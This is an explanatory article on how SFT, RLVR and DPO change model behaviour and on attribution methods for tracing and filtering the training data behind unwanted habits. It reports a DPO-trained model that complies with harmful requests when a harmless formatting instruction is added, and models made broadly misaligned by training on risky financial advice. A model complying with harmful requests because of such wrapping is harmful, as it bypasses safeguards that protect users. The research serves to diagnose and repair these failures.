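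SFT should disturb more of what a model already does than reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on text it didn't write. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on correct solutions with long reasoning by Qwen3-32B, and another with RLVR. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented information.

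| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved at mathematics, but SFT lowered the other three scores and RLVR raised them. Huan and colleagues interpret the falls as forgetting. But random yes-or-no guessing would get about half the answers right on HaluEval, so the SFT model's score of 2.3 suggests it mostly failed to give its answer in the expected form. A more lenient grader or the recovery test could show how much it had forgotten.

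The researchers also measured how far training had moved the models' internal representations. On mathematics, SFT moved them more than twice as far as RLVR. On the general tests, which include IFEval and HaluEval, the distances were almost the same (38.2 and 36.9), but the average score fell by 24.6 points after SFT and rose by 7.5 after RLVR. The size of the change in a model's representations therefore does not reliably indicate how much ability it has lost.

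In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) found a similar but less clear pattern in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised the MATH-500 score more than reinforcement learning on the same problems, but it also lowered scores more on GSM8K and most knowledge tests. Some of the difference may come from SFT's learning rate, which was about 50 times higher because neither method worked well at the other's rate. Rajani and colleagues also tried freezing the parts of the model thought to store facts, with inconclusive results, and call their findings preliminary.

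Reinforcement learning doesn't always overwrite less than SFT. In the InstructGPT experiments, the SFT model scored 65.9 on SQuADv2 with examples in the prompt, and the RLHF model scored only 52.0. The RLHF reward came from human preferences on customers' prompts, while the rewards in the two newer studies came from correct answers to mathematics problems, so what the reward covers may matter as much as the method. Neither of the newer studies tested DPO, which may behave more like SFT when it trains on answers written by other models.

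## Tracing a behaviour to its training data and removing it

When training has changed a habit or lowered a score, a developer can try to find the examples responsible, take them out and train again. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples caused a given behaviour. To test such an estimate, the developer has to:

1. measure how often the model shows the behaviour before and after training
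2. rank the training examples by how much each seems to contribute to it
3. remove the top-ranked examples, or change them
4. retrain from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings
5. retrain once more with as many examples removed at random, and compare.

Suppose DPO raises the share of answers that endorse a user's mistake from 10% to 30%, but only to 18% when the 10,000 top-ranked pairs are removed from the training data. If removing 10,000 random pairs instead results in 27%, the ranking accounts for only 9 points of the 12-point reduction. The other 3 come from training on less data, or from chance.

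Removing the examples tests whether they caused the behaviour. Swapping their chosen and rejected answers instead trains the model to prefer the answers that were originally rejected, which can reduce the behaviour even if other examples caused it.

### Ways to rank the examples

Gradient methods estimate how training on an example moves the model's weights, and how that movement affects the behaviour. Let g be the slopes of the loss on one example, with one slope for each weight, and let b be the slopes of some measure of the behaviour. The example's influence is

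influence = −b · H⁻¹g

where H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the training loss change as the weights move. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the slopes in g. For a toy model with two weights, take g = (−2, 1) and b = (3, 1), and ignore H. The influence is −(3 × (−2) + 1 × 1) = 5. It is positive, so giving this example more weight should make the behaviour more common, and removing the example should make it rarer.

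For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC, or leave it out. The formula also describes the effect of a tiny change in one training example's weight, and removing a tenth of the data is a much larger change.

Other methods compare activations. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for the preference pairs that had made a model more likely to answer certain harmful requests. They took 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and sometimes answered after it. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's in every training pair,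 and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction.

A probe usually means a simple classifier trained on activations to recognise a behaviour, and its scores rank the examples. (Xiao and Aranguri also call their direction a probe.) The simplest method uses another language model to read and score every example, so it needs no access to the original model's activations.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines gradients with a direction that represents the behaviour. Ordinary influence functions define the behaviour by a few test answers, so they can favour training examples that only share a topic with those answers. In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary method traced this answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief. When Kowal and colleagues replaced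 the answer in the formula with a direction for "evil", the method found training text about crime and oppression instead.

They also show how the faster methods follow from the slower one. If we replace the large matrices in the formula with the identity matrix, the influence depends only on how far the example pushes the activations along the chosen direction. We can approximate this push by subtracting the activations of the model's own answer from those of the training answer. Leaving out the model's own answer is faster still, but then an example can rank high for something the model already does and so won't learn from it. Preference pairs have an advantage here because each includes a second answer to subtract.

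On 1,000 examples, the fastest version took 57 seconds, the version that subtracts the model's own answer took 142, and the gradient methods took nearly 1,200, not counting the time spent preparing H. For 378,341 preference pairs, Xiao and Aranguri put the cost at about $30 for activation differences, $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge. Ranking the data often costs less than testing the ranking, because each test requires another training run.

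### A filter that worked

Xiao and Aranguri studied the DPO stage of OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests in their test. After DPO, it still refused them when they were asked plainly, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind from real conversations, 7.63% of its answers were harmful. A standard safety test would probably miss this because it presents harmful requests without formatting instructions.

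The top-ranked pairs suggested a cause. In many of them, the user made a harmful or explicit request with detailed style instructions, the chosen answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. GPT-4o had picked the chosen answers by grading the outputs of several models. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study, describes these pairs as apparently mislabelled. For some pairs, whether the label is wrong is a matter of judgement. For example, one of the five highest-ranked prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

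Xiao and Aranguri chose 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, either at random or by activation difference. They changed these pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table shows the results.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5 | 6.8% |
| Removed at random | 6.67% | 72.0 | 8.8% |
| Removed by ranking | 2.86% | 72.9 | 9.2% |
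| Labels switched at random | 4.96% | 68.5 | 10.8% |
| Labels switched by ranking | 1.66% | 68.2 | 11.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. Compared with the random controls, the reductions were 57% and 67%. The control matters more for label switching, since switching random labels cut the rate by about a third. Wrong labels probably weaken everything DPO teaches, including the harmful behaviour.

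The GSM8K scores fit that explanation. DPO had raised the score from 53.8 to 72.5. Removing pairs preserved that gain, but switching labels lowered the score by about 4 points, whether the pairs were top-ranked or random. The drop therefore seems to come from switching 30,000 labels rather than from making the model refuse more. A developer who looked only at the run with switched labels on top-ranked pairs might have concluded that safer behaviour reduces mathematical ability.

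It is less clear which ranking method works best. With only 3,000 pairs removed, the AI judge and the gradient method did better (3.48% and 3.75% harmful answers) than activation differences (5.13%). With 30,000 removed, activation differences did best, and the gradient method worsened to 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy for pairs that don't closely resemble the behaviour. But the three runs with random removals ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, so two runs can differ by 1.5 points even when neither uses a ranking, and the study doesn't repeat its runs with new seeds. The large reductions in harmful answers are well above 1.5 points, but some of the differences between methods are smaller.

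Twenty models had written the answers in the data. Removing every pair with an answer from the four models most implicated in one ranking cut the rate to 1.17%, the lowest in the study, while the GSM8K score stayed at 74.2. But this removed a much larger share of the data. Those four models had written more than 92,000 of the chosen answers, not counting the rejected ones, and fewer than 2% of any one model's chosen answers were among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. Without a control that removes as many pairs at random, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from choosing the right models.

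### A filter that mostly failed

Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried the same approach on SFT data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They took a sample of 25,000 examples from the data for the OLMo 3 Think model and trained the 7B base model on it with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. They chose seven behaviours that the trained model showed more often than the base model:

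- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

The researchers ranked the training examples with gradients, activations, probes and an AI judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, no method reliably did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use that wording any less. Removing the examples ranked highest by one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had hardly learned to act as an assistant, so it scored low on every behaviour.

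Changing the examples didn't reduce the model's use of bold text either. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

Training the base model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced most of the behaviours, although bold text and comforting phrases were less common. Filtering out examples of political opinions can't remove a political lean that appears after training on code.

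Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and training on coding problems alone did not increase it. When Rosser and Lee added the judge's or the probe's top-ranked examples to the coding data, the model began to refuse again. The effect in both directions is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

The methods might have been too weak to find the right examples, so Rosser and Lee tested them on data in which they knew which examples caused the bad behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

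| Ranking method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0% |

Three of the four methods clearly beat random removal in this test, so a general fault in the procedure did not cause the failure on ordinary data. But this test was much easier because half the examples were bad and easy to recognise. A habit in ordinary data may come from a few dozen examples or from a faint tendency in all of them.

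### Why the results differ

Xiao and Aranguri's success was also with refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. They differ in almost every other way, so we need other experiments to tell which differences matter.

One difference is that Xiao and Aranguri removed preference pairs. The OLMo 2 data contain some pairs that favour complying with harmful requests and others that favour refusing them. Once the pairs favouring compliance are removed, the remaining ones push the model back towards refusal. An SFT example has no rejected answer, so it can't push against a behaviour in this way. But removing pairs doesn't always work. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the pairs that seemed to teach a habit of writing odd fan fiction, the model still learned it during DPO.

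Rosser and Lee also trained their model much more lightly. Only 49% of its answers passed a test for usable assistant responses, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3 model. Many of their scores may therefore reflect how far the model had learned to act as an assistant, rather than the behaviour they were meant to measure. A full training run might show effects that this model's inconsistency hid.

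However, filtering can still work with light training on single examples. The test with financial advice used such training, and so did Kowal and colleagues, who mixed normal SFT data with harmful or faulty examples in equal parts. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the harmful traits in every mixture they tried.

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that most of the behaviours they studied were already in the base model, as parts of an assistant character that almost any chat data can bring out. That would explain why training on code was enough to produce a political lean. OLMo 3's midtraining had included instruction data and written-out reasoning. Starting the base model's reasoning with "Okay,", or scoring only its usable answers, brought it closer to the trained model on every behaviour and closed the whole gap on some, though "Okay," alone did not increase refusal.

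The explanation doesn't cover every case. SFT seemed to teach the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, yet filtering did not remove this behaviour. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better for this behaviour, but still less well than they expected.

A habit that the starting model lacks should be easier to remove. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) describes two such cases in the SFT data of Tülu 3. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 training examples. When the researchers removed the phrase from the data, the retrained model never used it. In the other case, about 250 examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject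 true premises too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding some with true premises, made this mistake less common.

Even refusal can be hard to remove by deleting training examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the SFT examples for OLMo 2 7B, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are better. Deleting examples lowered the score to between 0.806 and 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it most. Rewriting answers to comply lowered it to 0.631 for random examples and to as little as 0.416 for those chosen by influence. A better filter might still remove refusal, because Luo and colleagues deleted far fewer examples than Rosser and Lee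 did and used the type of ranking that had done worst in the test with financial advice.

The same pattern appeared in four models for abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting the examples or giving them more weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. These effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples, so the ranking did find examples where changing the answer has a strong effect. But a rewritten answer teaches the model something new, so the results don't show that the original answers caused the behaviour.

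### Reasoning habits

Neither Xiao and Aranguri nor Rosser and Lee tried to change a reasoning habit such as checking. Checking probably resembles the behaviours that filtering could not remove, rather than the refusals, because the OLMo 3 base model was already trained on much written-out reasoning before SFT. Deleting the SFT examples that contain checks may therefore hardly change how often the model checks. Preference pairs could still change the rate, because they can reward or penalise a habit wherever the model learned it.

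Murray and colleagues describe two habits that seem more fixable for a developer. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics data sets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, and 65% of the answers use a Python algebra package. The model can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The habit remained after both DPO and RLVR.

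In the other case, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for short answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed. The Tülu model evidently still had the ability to solve more of these questions, but the format prompted it to skip the working.

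Murray and colleagues found the likely sources of such habits by having a language model describe the features of every training prompt and answer. They then searched for training answers that resembled the unwanted answer and counted which features the prompts for those answers shared. They did not retrain the model without the suspected data for these two habits, so they have shown only a correlation between the habits and the data. Rewriting some of the exercises to include full working, then retraining, would test whether the link is causal.

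The ranking method can also miss faulty mathematics. One of Kowal and colleagues' data mixtures contained school word problems with faulty solutions, which made the model behave worse on unrelated questions. The fastest activation method sometimes failed to find these solutions, presumably because an arithmetic mistake doesn't look like malice. A direction for carelessness might work better. For a visible habit such as checking, an AI judge or a text search may be enough.

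Removing random pairs isn't a sufficient control for such an experiment. When the preferred solution in a pair includes checking, it is often also the correct or longer one. If a developer removes these pairs and the mathematics score falls, the cause could be the loss of pairs that favour correct solutions. The control runs should therefore remove pairs with the same mix of correctness and length, but in which the two solutions don't differ in checking.

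Suppose DPO lowers a model's checking rate from 40% to 25%. Retraining without the 10,000 pairs that seem most responsible gives 36%, and retraining without 10,000 matched pairs gives 27%. If the difference between the two retrained models holds across several seeds, the pairs account for about 9 of the 15 points lost. Adding those pairs to a training run that lacks them should lower the rate again, just as adding refusals to the coding data brought refusal back. If accuracy rises and falls with the checking rate, the change in checking probably explains at least part of the change in accuracy. The recovery test could then show whether the model had kept the underlying ability while its accuracy was low.

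Xiao and Aranguri may already have found a suitable habit. They compared the activation changes on user prompts with those in the training pairs and grouped similar patterns, without specifying a behaviour in advance. In OLMo 3 7B, one group seemed to show that DPO taught the model to state criteria, such as a word limit, and apply them as it reasons. They did not try to remove this habit.
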